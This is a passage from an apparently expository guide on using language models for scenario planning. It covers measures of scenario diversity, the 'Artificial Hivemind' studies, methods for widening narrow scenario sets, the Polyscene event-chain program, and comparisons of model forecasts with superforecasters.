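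| Conflicts end in an agreement | A marine insurer | Attacks on ships continue at a low level until 2040 |
| Automation lowers costs | The engineers who maintain the cranes | The new system fails often and ties the port to one supplier |
| Goods keep arriving by sea | A rail freight company | Overland routes take the most profitable cargo |

The check works best on all the drafts, before the final set is chosen. Four drafts can easily share an assumption by chance. But even an assumption that holds in 70% of a model's scenarios would appear in all of twenty separate drafts less than one time in a thousand. An assumption found in all twenty therefore almost certainly reflects a strong leaning in the model or something in the request.

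The planner should also run the check on the last set of scenarios that people wrote without a model. If the same assumption appears there, changing the software won't remove it. A model can help with the first two steps, because people can compare its lists with the scenarios. The third step needs outsiders, since a model may invent critics who share its leanings and colleagues may share the assumption. No experiment has yet tested whether the check improves scenario sets, but it takes little time and doesn't require knowing the model's leanings.

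## Measuring how varied a set of scenarios is

Looking for shared assumptions helps planners decide what to add, but it doesn't show whether their set was unusually narrow. For that, they need a measure that works equally well on scenarios from different models or a workshop. Researchers either use software to score how similar the texts are, or label the idea in each text and count the labels. Software can score thousands of texts in minutes, but the scores are easy to misread.

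### Similarity scores

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with related meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual similarity score for two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A score of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts have almost nothing in common. Researchers score a whole set by averaging the scores of all its pairs. A set of 20 scenarios has 190 pairs.

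The score reflects everything that two texts share, not only their ideas. Two scenarios for the port company will mention the same terminal and year, probably in the same briefing style, so they may score highly even if the terminal goes bankrupt in one and has a record year in the other. Planners can therefore learn little from an average of 0.8 until they know what clearly different futures for the same port would score.

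### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The best-known figures come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random from the whole collection.

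Responses from different models also resembled one another, with average similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models converge on similar ideas independently, and warned that combining several models may not restore variety.

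In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reproduced the measurement but disputed its meaning in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They asked 15 mostly newer models for metaphors on twelve topics and found an average similarity of 0.805 within each model, so the newer models were about as repetitive on this measure. They objected mainly to the comparison with randomly paired answers, which can pair a blurb for an invented religion with a prediction about doubling the oxygen in the air. Answers to the same question will be more alike than that, whether people or models write them.

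They looked for a fairer reference point in the original study's data. They had Claude Fable 5 label the core idea of each answer to 15 requests, and used software to group the answers to 50 requests by their embeddings. Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 by the first method and 0.72 by the second. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, so two answers can pass that threshold even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief.

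Similarity scores only modestly predicted whether two answers shared an idea. A pair that shared an idea scored higher than a pair that didn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of the original effect survived. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of all same-request pairs in the original study scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. People answering the same request also sometimes repeat each other's ideas, so their answers would probably exceed the rate for pairs with different ideas too. The surviving effect therefore shows that models repeat ideas, but not that they repeat them more than people do.

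The description of two clusters was inaccurate. Of 750 time metaphors from the 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. Some answers offered several metaphors. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% a weaver. Both collections had one dominant idea and many rare ones, much like the port's four futures after training. Time was also an unusually narrow topic. The most common idea accounted for 68% of labelled metaphors about time, but only 23% of those about nature.

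The two sides also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models, because relying on sampling methods leaves users to choose the right method. Schaeffer and colleagues say this conclusion is unsupported, partly because rewording the requests made the embeddings more varied.

Neither study compared the models with people. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so the models could be using it often because they have collapsed or because they have learned how people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

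### People answering the same requests

In October 2026, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues added a human baseline in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, using a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They chose 390 requests in 13 languages, most with about three human answers each, and had 23 open-weight models answer each request 50 times. The table combines their results with the earlier ones. All three studies used the same embedding model but different requests, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

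| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models, unrelated requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Different people, same request | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Models, same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Different models, same request | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Different models, same request | 0.71–0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
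| One model repeatedly, same request | 0.81 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| One model repeatedly, same request | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, which score 0.75 and 0.66 respectively. The gap is larger when one model answers repeatedly, but that compares one model with several people. Davey and colleagues defend the single-model comparison because most people hear from many other people but consult the same model.

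The comparison with humans is limited because the study had only three answers per request and included none of the proprietary models that most planners use. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the human ones. Length probably doesn't explain the result, since cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap on the two measures where the researchers tried it. In Basque, answers from different people were more alike than answers from different models.

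The score also depends on the embedding model. The same human answers scored 0.66 with one model and 0.73 with another, so a threshold such as 0.8 doesn't carry over between models.

The original study showed that models' answers to the same request score as very similar, both within and across models. The critique showed that such scores are a poor measure of how many ideas the answers contain. The added human baseline makes it fairly clear that open-weight models answer everyday requests more uniformly than people do, and the comparison of short stories found that frontier models' stories are also more uniform than people's. None of these studies measured a set of scenarios.

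Planners can use embeddings to find near-duplicates among hundreds of drafts, or to compare a model's scenarios with human ones written from the same brief. But they have to label the scenarios to learn how many different futures a set contains.

### The effective number

Counting labels is misleading when some are much more common than others. A set with 16 scenarios about steady growth and one each about four other futures contains five themes, but most of it is repetition. Ecologists have the same difficulty with forests in which one species dominates. Their solution is the effective number, which is how many equally common types would give the same variety. The usual version, which *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* explains, is the exponential of the Shannon entropy:

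$$D = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of scenarios with theme $i$, and the expression in brackets is the entropy. Suppose 20 scenarios fall into five themes, split 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, which gives an entropy of about 1.16 and an effective number of about 3.2. The effective number would be 5 if each theme had four scenarios, and 1 if all 20 scenarios shared one theme.

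The effective number is also easier to interpret than the entropy when planners combine sets. If they add 20 scenarios with the same split across five entirely new themes, the effective number doubles to 6.4, while the entropy rises only from 1.16 to 1.85.

A single number can't show how the themes are distributed. In Schaeffer and colleagues' collection of time metaphors, 617 answers made only one comparison. The river accounted for 85% of them, yet their effective number was 1.86, close to the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. Planners should also report the share of the largest theme.

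The result also depends on how specific the labels are. In the example, splitting the theme with 12 scenarios into two themes of six raises the effective number from 3.2 to 4.8, even though the scenarios haven't changed. Comparing a model's scenarios with people's is therefore fair only if the same labels apply to both. The formula also treats all themes as equally different, so it counts two kinds of tariff dispute as no more alike than a tariff dispute and an earthquake.

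Some measures avoid labelling, which takes time, by calculating an effective number from similarity scores. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) describes several. The best known is from Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022). Software puts the similarities between all $n$ texts into a square table, divides every entry by $n$ and calculates the table's eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can replace the shares in the formula.

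For two texts with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Different ideas in the Hivemind data had a similarity of roughly 0.7, which gives a Vendi Score of about 1.5, although a person would count two ideas. The score therefore needs a reference point, just as average similarity does. It is useful for comparing two sets written from the same brief, but not for counting the distinct futures in a set.

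### Measuring a set step by step

For a set of a few dozen scenarios, labelling by hand is practical. The steps could be:

1. Before generating anything, write a checklist of futures that the organisation already knows to be possible. Earlier research, old scenario sets and outside specialists can all supply entries.
2. Give the model's brief to several people, who each write scenarios separately and without a model. It is safest to have them do this in the same room, given what happened to the crowdsourced metaphors.
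3. Reduce every scenario to two short statements, one describing the end state and one describing the causal route to it. This removes most differences in length and style.
4. Mix the model's and people's scenarios, and have two people label them without knowing who wrote which. Two scenarios share a theme only if both the end state and the route match.
5. Count the themes, calculate the effective number and the largest share for each set, and mark which entries on the checklist appear.

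The labels need both parts because similar endings can call for different plans. If a rival port takes the terminal's customers, lower prices might win them back, but lower prices won't help if a war has closed the shipping route. One cause can also lead to different endings, since the same war could ruin one port and bring new traffic to another.

Suppose the port company gets 20 scenarios from a model and eight from its staff:

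| End state and causal route | Model | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic grows because regional trade expands | 12 | 3 |
| Traffic falls because tariffs rise | 4 | 2 |
| Traffic falls because a rival port cuts its prices | 2 | 1 |
| Traffic falls because a war closes the shipping route | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic is steady, but failed automation raises costs | 1 | 1 |
| Traffic falls because the largest customer builds its own terminal | 0 | 1 |

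Both sets contain five themes, but the model needed 20 scenarios to reach them. The effective numbers are 3.2 for the model and 4.5 for the staff. The comparison is still slightly unfair to the staff, because effective numbers tend to be too low in small samples, as *How does variation in total and relative abundance contribute to gradients* notes. Eight scenarios, for example, cannot have an effective number above 8.

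To compare samples of different sizes, ecologists use rarefaction, repeatedly drawing random subsets of the larger sample that match the size of the smaller one. *Characteristics of tropical human-modified forests after 20 years of natural regeneration* uses it to compare plots with different numbers of trees. A random eight of the model's 20 scenarios would contain 3.4 themes on average, compared with five in the staff's eight. About one draw in fifteen would contain all five of the model's themes. This suggests that the staff's set is more varied, but eight scenarios are too few to be sure.

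Unlike any single number, the table also shows which scenarios each set is missing. Only the model's set includes a war, and only the staff's includes a customer leaving. A planner would want both scenarios, whichever set scores higher.

The checklist is meant to catch futures missing from both sets. *BARE* (2025) shows how persistent such gaps can be. It used two versions of Llama 3.1 to write messages in the style of a collection with 20 known topics. After 500 messages, the post-trained version had covered 14 topics and the base model 19. A measure of variety alone couldn't have identified the six topics the post-trained version missed, and most planners would make far fewer than 500 attempts.

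### Testing on a past date

A checklist contains only futures that somebody has thought of, so planners can also test the model on a past date, for which the outcome is known. They write a brief using only what people knew on that date, have the model write a fixed number of scenarios, and check whether any of them matches later events in both the end state and the route to it. Archives can sometimes supply scenarios that people wrote at the time. For example, Shell's six scenarios of September 1972 would be a natural comparison for a model given a brief on the oil market of that month.

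*Time-R1* (2025) automates a version of this. A model wrote news items for months from July 2024 onwards, software kept 40 varied items for each month, and similarity scores measured how closely these matched the real news. Similarity has the same drawback as before, since a vague item about an election could score well in any month with an election. Having people check end states and routes would be slower but stricter.

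Checking scenarios against what happened after a single past date proves little, because a good set can miss an event that was unlikely and a poor set can include it by luck. Planners need to test a range of dates and compare the same number of scenarios from the model and from people, since a larger set has more chances to match. Whoever writes the brief knows which facts turned out to matter, so it is better to assemble it from documents of the period than from memory.

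The most serious difficulty is that the model may already know what happened next, as it almost certainly does for the 1973 embargo. Telling it to ignore that knowledge helps only partly. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The instruction removed 48% of their advantage on questions whose outcomes were in their training data. It removed 91% of the advantage in business but 33% in politics and geopolitics, where planners might most want to run such a test.

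Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem either. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, over 98% of the reasoning texts didn't mention later events, yet the advantage remained. It was larger in models trained to reason, even though slightly fewer of their texts mentioned later events.

The safest dates are after the model's training data end, with web search switched off or limited to pages from before the date. For a new model, this leaves only a few months of events, too short a period for most scenarios. Researchers have also trained models entirely on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), unrelated to the workshop tool of a similar name, describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists others, including a series with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

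These models avoid most of the leakage, but *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes Talkie as too small to forecast reliably, so its scenarios would reveal little about those of a current assistant. A slower alternative is to store scenarios written today by a model and by people, unopened, and compare both sets with events five years later. The model will be obsolete by then, but the planners will know whether the gaps in its scenarios mattered.

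### Why variety alone is a poor target

Meaningless text can score as very varied when variety is measured by similarity alone. Davey and colleagues compared 253 pairs of models, and in 245 of them the two models' answers were more alike than different people's answers. The other eight pairs scored as more varied than people, but each included one of two very small models whose answers in languages other than English often became incoherent.

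Counting themes has the same weakness. If the port's model adds a 21st scenario in which containers travel by teleportation, the effective number rises from 3.2 to 3.6. It would rise just as much for a future that is possible in general but already ruled out by events, such as one in which Wack's flood never arrives. A team that rewards variety alone will tend to collect scenarios that are useless for planning.

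Some measures are designed to correct for this. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) adds a quality score for each item, and *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) includes a coherence factor that lowers the score of pure noise. But a combined score can rise because the scenarios are better written, even though their range has shrunk, as in the earlier example of quality-weighted variety.

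For a few dozen scenarios, it is simpler to screen first and count afterwards. Before learning who wrote each scenario, the labellers remove any that are impossible, self-contradictory or irrelevant to the decision, and record how many they removed from each set. They should name the impossibility or contradiction each time. If they can reject a scenario just because it seems far-fetched, they will probably remove some of the futures the organisation most needs to consider.

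## Widening a set that is too narrow

Once a count shows that 12 of the port's 20 scenarios tell the same story of growing trade, the planners can try to widen the set in two ways. They can seek less usual answers by changing the request, the role the model plays, the language or the model itself. This takes minutes, but they can't control how the new scenarios will differ. They can also decide the differences themselves and have the model write scenarios to fit. This takes anything from an afternoon to weeks, but it can produce futures that the model would hardly ever write unprompted.

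### Rewording the request

The easiest remedy is to ask for something less obvious. Schaeffer and colleagues, who disputed the evidence for the Artificial Hivemind, tested five rewordings of their plain request for a metaphor. One asked for a "creative" metaphor, another for an original one without clichés, and a third for one inspired by an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the fifth told it to consider what most language models would write and then take a different approach. The researchers fixed the wordings in advance and collected 50 answers to each from 15 models on 12 topics.

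All five rewordings made the embeddings more varied. The poet rewording increased variety the most, raising the effective number of directions in which the embeddings varied from 44 to 120 across all the models. The gain was smaller when the ideas were labelled. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that chance could easily produce. The share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Those answers may be more original or just more muddled, and the researchers didn't measure quality.

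So rewording reduces the share of the most common idea, but there is no clear sign that it adds new ones. If the share of the port's growth story fell by the same proportion, that story would still account for eight or nine of the 20 scenarios.

Thennal D K and Hatzel had even less success with similar methods in their study of short stories. They had groups of models write in turn, showed each model all the earlier stories from its group, and told it to write one as different as possible. Stories by the same model became less alike, but the models' stories were still much closer to one another than to people's. The researchers also varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for three copies of a small Olmo model. Self-similarity fell from 99% to 77% in the copy trained only on example answers, but hardly changed in the two that had been through preference training.

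The two studies are compatible because they measured change differently. Schaeffer and colleagues compared reworded answers with the same models' plain answers, so any change counted. Thennal D K and Hatzel asked which of two stories was closer to a third. By that test, models' stories can become much more different from one another and still be closer to each other than to any story a person wrote. The tasks also differ. A metaphor usually contains one idea, so a model that avoids the obvious idea has changed the whole answer. In a story, a model can change the setting and characters but keep the same course of events. Scenarios are more like stories, so planners should expect the weaker result found for stories.

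### Asking for many answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse to raters' taste for familiar text, propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. The planner asks for several scenarios in one reply, each with its probability, instead of requesting one scenario twenty times. A model asked for one answer typically gives the most common one, whereas a typical list with probabilities covers a range of answers. The method uses the mismatch described earlier, in which GPT-4o could state a 70/30 split but not produce one through repeated requests. In creative writing, Zhang and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as with direct requests.

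Asking a model for a whole distribution at once can produce much more variety than asking it repeatedly for one item. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the two approaches on travel destinations. A single request for a whole distribution returned 34 or 35 destinations, with about as much variety as 16 to 19 equally common ones. Repeated requests for one destination kept returning the same very few.

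Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come from asking for a list, and the probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about the same as, or worse than, simply asking for all the answers at once. On simple questions with up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of the possible answers after a plain request and 84% when it also had to give probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 89% and 90%.

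Longer lists also helped. With the plain request, GPT-4o's coverage rose from 48% with 10 answers to 67% with 20 and 90% with 50. A planner should therefore ask for 50 one-line outlines rather than five finished scenarios, then pick some and have the model write up each in a new conversation. The end of a long list will contain some nonsense, but the planner can reject a one-line outline in seconds.

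*Gacha Decoding* (2026) describes an automatic method that also separates the plan from the prose. One request produces a short plan at a temperature of 1.2, and another turns it into a full answer at the normal temperature, which keeps the prose readable. But the plans differ only because tokens are picked at random, so a model that nearly always plans a growth scenario will continue to do so.

### Personas and simulated panels

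Planners can also give the model a role, such as a marine insurer or a union official, in the hope that each role will raise different concerns. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) tried this with a whole panel. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds, and an organiser feeds the group's answers back to them. In this study, GPT-4o-mini played both the experts and the organiser, who turned the answers into new questions. A program chose each expert's nationality, education and professional background at random. Panels of five or 15 personas discussed the future of generative AI for five rounds, in 12 runs.

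Geopolitical tension and international collaboration came up in all 12 runs, and economic inequality in 11. Of the 14 themes the study identified, panels of five covered an average of 7.5 per run and panels of 15 covered 7.7, so tripling the panel size hardly widened the discussion. The larger panels raised three themes that the smaller ones never did: sustainability, psychological effects, and the effect of booms and recessions. Each came up in only two or three of the six large-panel runs, so a planner who ran one large panel would probably have missed at least one of them.

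The personas were also mostly positive about the technology and mentioned risks only in passing, partly because of how the questions were framed, according to the study. It also suggests that a role in a prompt is unlikely to remove a bias that comes from training. No human panel answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether people would have repeated themselves less. Geopolitics, for example, would probably come up in any serious discussion of the subject.

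Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had Gemini 3 Flash play five experts on Germany's energy transition, covering policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the wider world. They instructed the simulated experts to challenge one another and not to agree too quickly. The experts still had to settle on one answer for every item, which discards much of the variety their argument produced. But the full transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words, preserve the dissent, so a planner who wants a wider set of scenarios could search such transcripts for rejected positions.

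Personas probably help most when they bring in material the model wouldn't have chosen. The literary experiment that found unusually varied AI fiction used 233 invented author biographies rather than a few job titles. The Delphi study suggests giving each persona different sources of information, though it didn't test this. For the port, that could mean giving the "insurer" a real insurer's report on attacks at sea and the "engineer" the cranes' maintenance log.

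### Other models and other languages

Switching to another model widens the set more than asking the same one again. In the comparison by Davey and colleagues, one model's outputs were more similar to each other than those from a group of people, and switching models closed about half of that gap. Even the two least similar model families scored 0.72 for similarity, compared with 0.66 for people. Similarity scores are a poor guide to the number of ideas, so the port's planners would do better to generate ten scenarios with a second model, label them, and check for new themes.

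Prompting in another language is less promising. Davey and colleagues found that models repeated themselves more than people did in all 13 languages they tested, with the smallest gap in Basque. They checked four explanations for the differences between languages: how many tokens a language needs, how much text exists in it, how complex its word forms are, and how well each model translates into it. Only translation quality predicted the gap. Models gave less varied answers in the languages they translated into better, and this held after the researchers excluded cases where models often replied in the wrong language.

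This association doesn't show that fluency causes repetition. Still, switching from English to another language that the model writes well probably won't add much variety. The researchers also didn't test a mixture of languages. Each language had its own questions, so the results can't show whether a model's Polish and Spanish answers to the same question contain different ideas. Translating the request is probably most useful for subjects on which countries disagree, such as the war in Ukraine, where the language used has changed which framing models accept.

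### Choosing the combinations before writing

All these remedies leave the choice of futures to the model. Planners can make that choice themselves by listing combinations of driver values before anyone writes prose.

Suppose the port's planners pick four drivers with three possible values each. That gives 3⁴, or 81, combinations, which is too many to write up. But they can choose nine so that any two differ on at least three drivers. To do so, they number each driver's values 0, 1 and 2, and use each of the nine possible pairs of values for the first two drivers, $a$ and $b$, once. The third driver gets the value $a+b$ and the fourth gets $a+2b$. If a result is 3 or more, they subtract 3 until it is below 3.

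| Trade | Main shipping route | Crane automation | Largest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Open | Works | Stays |
| Falls | Disrupted | Delayed | Leaves |
| Falls | Closed | Fails | Cuts back |
| Steady | Open | Delayed | Cuts back |
| Steady | Disrupted | Fails | Stays |
| Steady | Closed | Works | Leaves |
| Grows | Open | Fails | Leaves |
| Grows | Disrupted | Works | Cuts back |
| Grows | Closed | Delayed | Stays |

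At most nine combinations can be chosen so that every two differ on at least three drivers. The first two drivers have only nine pairs of values, so at least two of any ten combinations would share a pair and could differ only on the other two drivers. If nine are picked at random, an average of about 14 of the 36 pairs of combinations would differ on two drivers or fewer.

The table limits growth to three scenarios out of nine, whatever the model would have produced by itself. It also pairs every value of one driver with every value of each other driver exactly once, so the planners see a closed route combined with falling, with steady and with growing trade. The model then writes up each row in a separate conversation, and someone checks each scenario against its row, because a model may soften a bad outcome or add a recovery that isn't in the row.

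As with any matrix, a driver missing from the table is missing from all nine futures. The arithmetic also weights every difference equally, though whether the customer cuts back or leaves may matter far more to the port than whether automation is late or fails. The planners can discard rows that would lead to the same decisions, but they should look at all nine first.

### Removing combinations that contradict themselves

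Some combinations don't make sense. Trade through the port can hardly grow while its main shipping route is closed, unless the closure diverts ships to it from elsewhere. The simplest consistency filter is a list of pairs of values that can't occur together. Ruling out growth with a closed route removes nine of the 81 possible combinations, but only the last row of the table. The table's other eight combinations still differ from one another on at least three drivers. Planners should write down a reason for every pair they rule out, since a pair that only looks odd may be the start of a useful scenario.

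Ross and Ross use a graded filter called cross-impact balance. Their simulated panel gave scores from −3 to +3 for how strongly each value of one driver hinders or promotes each value of another. Within a given combination, the support for any value $v$ of one driver is the sum of the scores it gets from all the other drivers:

$$\text{support}(v)=\sum_{k} s(x_k, v)$$

Here $x_k$ is the combination's value for each other driver $k$, and $s(x_k, v)$ is the score for the effect of $x_k$ on $v$. A combination is consistent if, for every driver, no other value has more support than the one in the combination.

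In the third row of the table, trade falls, the route closes, automation fails and the largest customer cuts back. If the first three values score −2, −2 and −1 for "stays", +1, +1 and 0 for "cuts back", and +1, +2 and +1 for "leaves", the totals are −5, +2 and +4. "Leaves" has the highest total, but the row has "cuts back", so the filter rejects it.

Yet a customer could easily cut back in those circumstances without leaving. Cross-impact balance keeps the futures in which each driver takes its best-supported value. Used strictly, it can reject other possible futures and narrow a set that planners were trying to widen. Ross and Ross soften it by varying the scores at random, more widely where the panel was less confident, and by adding shocks. They also warn that a consistent combination doesn't guarantee a coherent story, and that the method doesn't explicitly model a break in how the system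 works. Such breaks are often what planners most want to explore.

The German case has 15 drivers with three values each, which gives about 14 million combinations and requires 1,890 separate scores, so it is understandable to delegate the scoring. But whoever provides the scores decides which futures stay in the set. A model biased toward the success of new technology will score the matrix accordingly, and the result will reflect that bias while looking like a neutral calculation. People can't check 1,890 scores carefully, but they can look up which ones eliminated the most combinations and debate those.

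A filter may still leave dozens of combinations, from which planners need a few that differ widely. *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (Carlsen, 2024) compares ChatGPT-3.5 with an analytical method, Scenario Diversity Analysis, on the related task of judging how different existing scenarios are. The scenarios were the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about the world up to 2100 that climate researchers use. Scenario Diversity Analysis calculates a distance between each pair, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 compared the texts, an exercise that took less than 15 minutes.

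The chatbot correctly grouped SSP2 with SSP4, the closest pair at a distance of 2.2, and singled out SSP3, which is far from most of the others. But it also grouped SSP1 with SSP5 because it took both to be about sustainable development. SSP5 in fact describes rapid growth powered by fossil fuels, and its distance from SSP1 is 3.9. The mistake would matter to a planner who can use only three scenarios. The three with the largest total distance are SSP1, SSP3 and SSP5, but a planner who followed the chatbot would probably drop SSP1 or SSP5 as a near-duplicate.

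Carlsen considers the chatbot's performance relatively good, and current models would probably do better. But the test covered only five well-known scenarios, which may have been in ChatGPT's training data, and it didn't require ChatGPT to generate any. Carlsen also points out that most scenarios for sustainable development, nearly all of them written by people, fit into six broad types, such as business as usual or regional competition.

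### Searching for chains of events

A combination of driver values describes where the world ends up but not how it gets there. The search program that Abdelwahed and colleagues built, called Polyscene, works out the route as well. It doesn't use a language model. Analysts provide the following:

- a list of events, each with preconditions (what must be true before it can happen) and effects;
- the starting situation and what each actor wants;
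- the drivers, and the values that the organisation expects them to have;
- a budget, which is the largest number of events a scenario may contain.

The program searches every chain of events that fits the budget and returns one scenario for each reachable combination of final driver values.

The researchers illustrate this with a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis. A war can break out at any time. The United States can resupply Israel only if there is a war, and the oil producers can impose an embargo only after the resupply and while they are united. The producers can also split, after which the US economy can grow. There are 14 possible chains of up to three events, including one in which nothing happens. In ten of them, a war or a split leads to nothing further, which the program forbids. Two more leave the United States' ability to buy oil unchanged, so they are irrelevant to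 the question. The remaining two, a war that ends in an embargo and a split that ends in growth, become the scenarios.

Polyscene's rules can still narrow the set, even though it doesn't favour familiar futures. Unless the analyst switches the rule off, an accident such as a storm can appear only if an actor's later action depends on it, so a misfortune that nobody in the model can respond to never enters a scenario. The program also keeps only one route to each end state. If the port's only driver were traffic, a price war and an armed conflict would count as the same future, although they call for different plans.

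### What Polyscene caught and missed

The researchers ran the program on five situations as they stood on 1 January 2021, with a limit of five events, and compared the results with what happened over the next five years.

| Situation | Outcomes in the set that happened | What the set missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wars among six countries | Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel and Iran–US | The war in Ukraine overlapping with either of the others |
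| Suez Canal | Blockage in March 2021; ships diverted from December 2023 | Factories in Europe stopping for lack of parts in January 2024 |
| Panama Canal | Some cargo diverted | Drought as the cause, and rail as the alternative |
| Port of Baltimore | Port closed and ships diverted in 2024 | A surge in demand and a surcharge that no source records |
| Strait of Hormuz | None | None of its three disruptions occurred |

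The program put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war in at least one scenario, including all three pairs that later fought. Its starting data classed only seven pairs as hostile or tense, and all five of its wars came from those seven. Picking five of the seven at random would catch all three wars 29% of the time, compared with about 2% for picking five of all 15. Random choice from all 15 is too easy a standard, because anyone who followed the news in January 2021 could have ruled out most of the pairs.

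The scoring was also generous. In the comparison with history, a two-day exchange of strikes counted as a war, although the program's starting data required at least 280 reported uses of force by each side within a week. The scenarios also often predicted the right outcome but the wrong events leading to it. In the Russia-Ukraine scenario, Ukraine appeals to Iran for support against Russia, while in the real war Iran supplied Russia with drones. In the Suez scenario, the canal is blocked and then cleared, while in reality shipping lines left the Red Sea because of attacks on ships.

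The program misses some futures because its event budget is too small. Raising the budget from five events to seven increases the number of futures for the six countries from eight to 11. In one of the new futures, the war in Ukraine and a war between Iran and the United States happen at the same time. For Suez, the program found the same three outcomes even with seven events, and none included the factory stoppages. In the program's model, a factory stops only after a long series of late deliveries has used up its stock.

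Hindsight is the most serious problem. The researchers published in October 2026 and knew what had happened when they chose what to model. They took some precautions. The 65 event types in the war scenarios follow a 2002 classification, and the shipping events come from research published before 2021. The researchers don't count the 2021 Suez blockage as a success because they used it to set their thresholds. They present the comparison as an illustration rather than an independent test.

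But they still chose the countries and the routes. Few analysts in January 2021 would have put Baltimore on a short list with Suez, Panama and Hormuz, and it was presumably included because a ship brought down a bridge there in 2024. A choice like that can make the program seem better at anticipating events than it is, even if every event on the list comes from an old source. In a fairer test, people who don't know the outcome would choose the subject, the events and the drivers. In practice, that means choosing them now and waiting to see what happens.

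Planners who use such a program for a real decision don't know what will happen, so they will probably leave out more than the researchers did. The missing railway across Panama shows how easy it is to overlook something. Outsiders can read the whole event list, which is an advantage over a pile of finished scenarios. A rail company could spot the omission in a few minutes. A language model can propose additions too, and a bad suggestion does little harm when it is one line on a list that people check before the search begins.

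## How far to trust the model's probabilities

Once the port company has a wide set of scenarios, it has to divide a budget for precautions among them. The strategy director asks a model how likely each future is and gets 60% for one and 10% for another. Nobody can check those numbers for years. But researchers have scored models on thousands of shorter-term questions whose answers are now known, and compared their scores with those of some of the best human forecasters.

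The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2$$

A forecast's score is $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Researchers average the scores over many questions. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

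### From a clear deficit to likely parity

The best-known comparison of models with human forecasters is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of the 500 questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices. The rest are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. The human scores come from 39 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments) who answered one round in July 2024. Today's models answer different questions, so the institute adjusts all scores for difficulty.

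According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, superforecasters were clearly ahead in October 2025, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (lower is better). By early 2026 the gap had shrunk to 0.017. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds extended the trend and expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, though their 95% interval ran from January 2026 to November 2027.

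In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. The gap between it and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so chance could easily explain it. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no model had done before.

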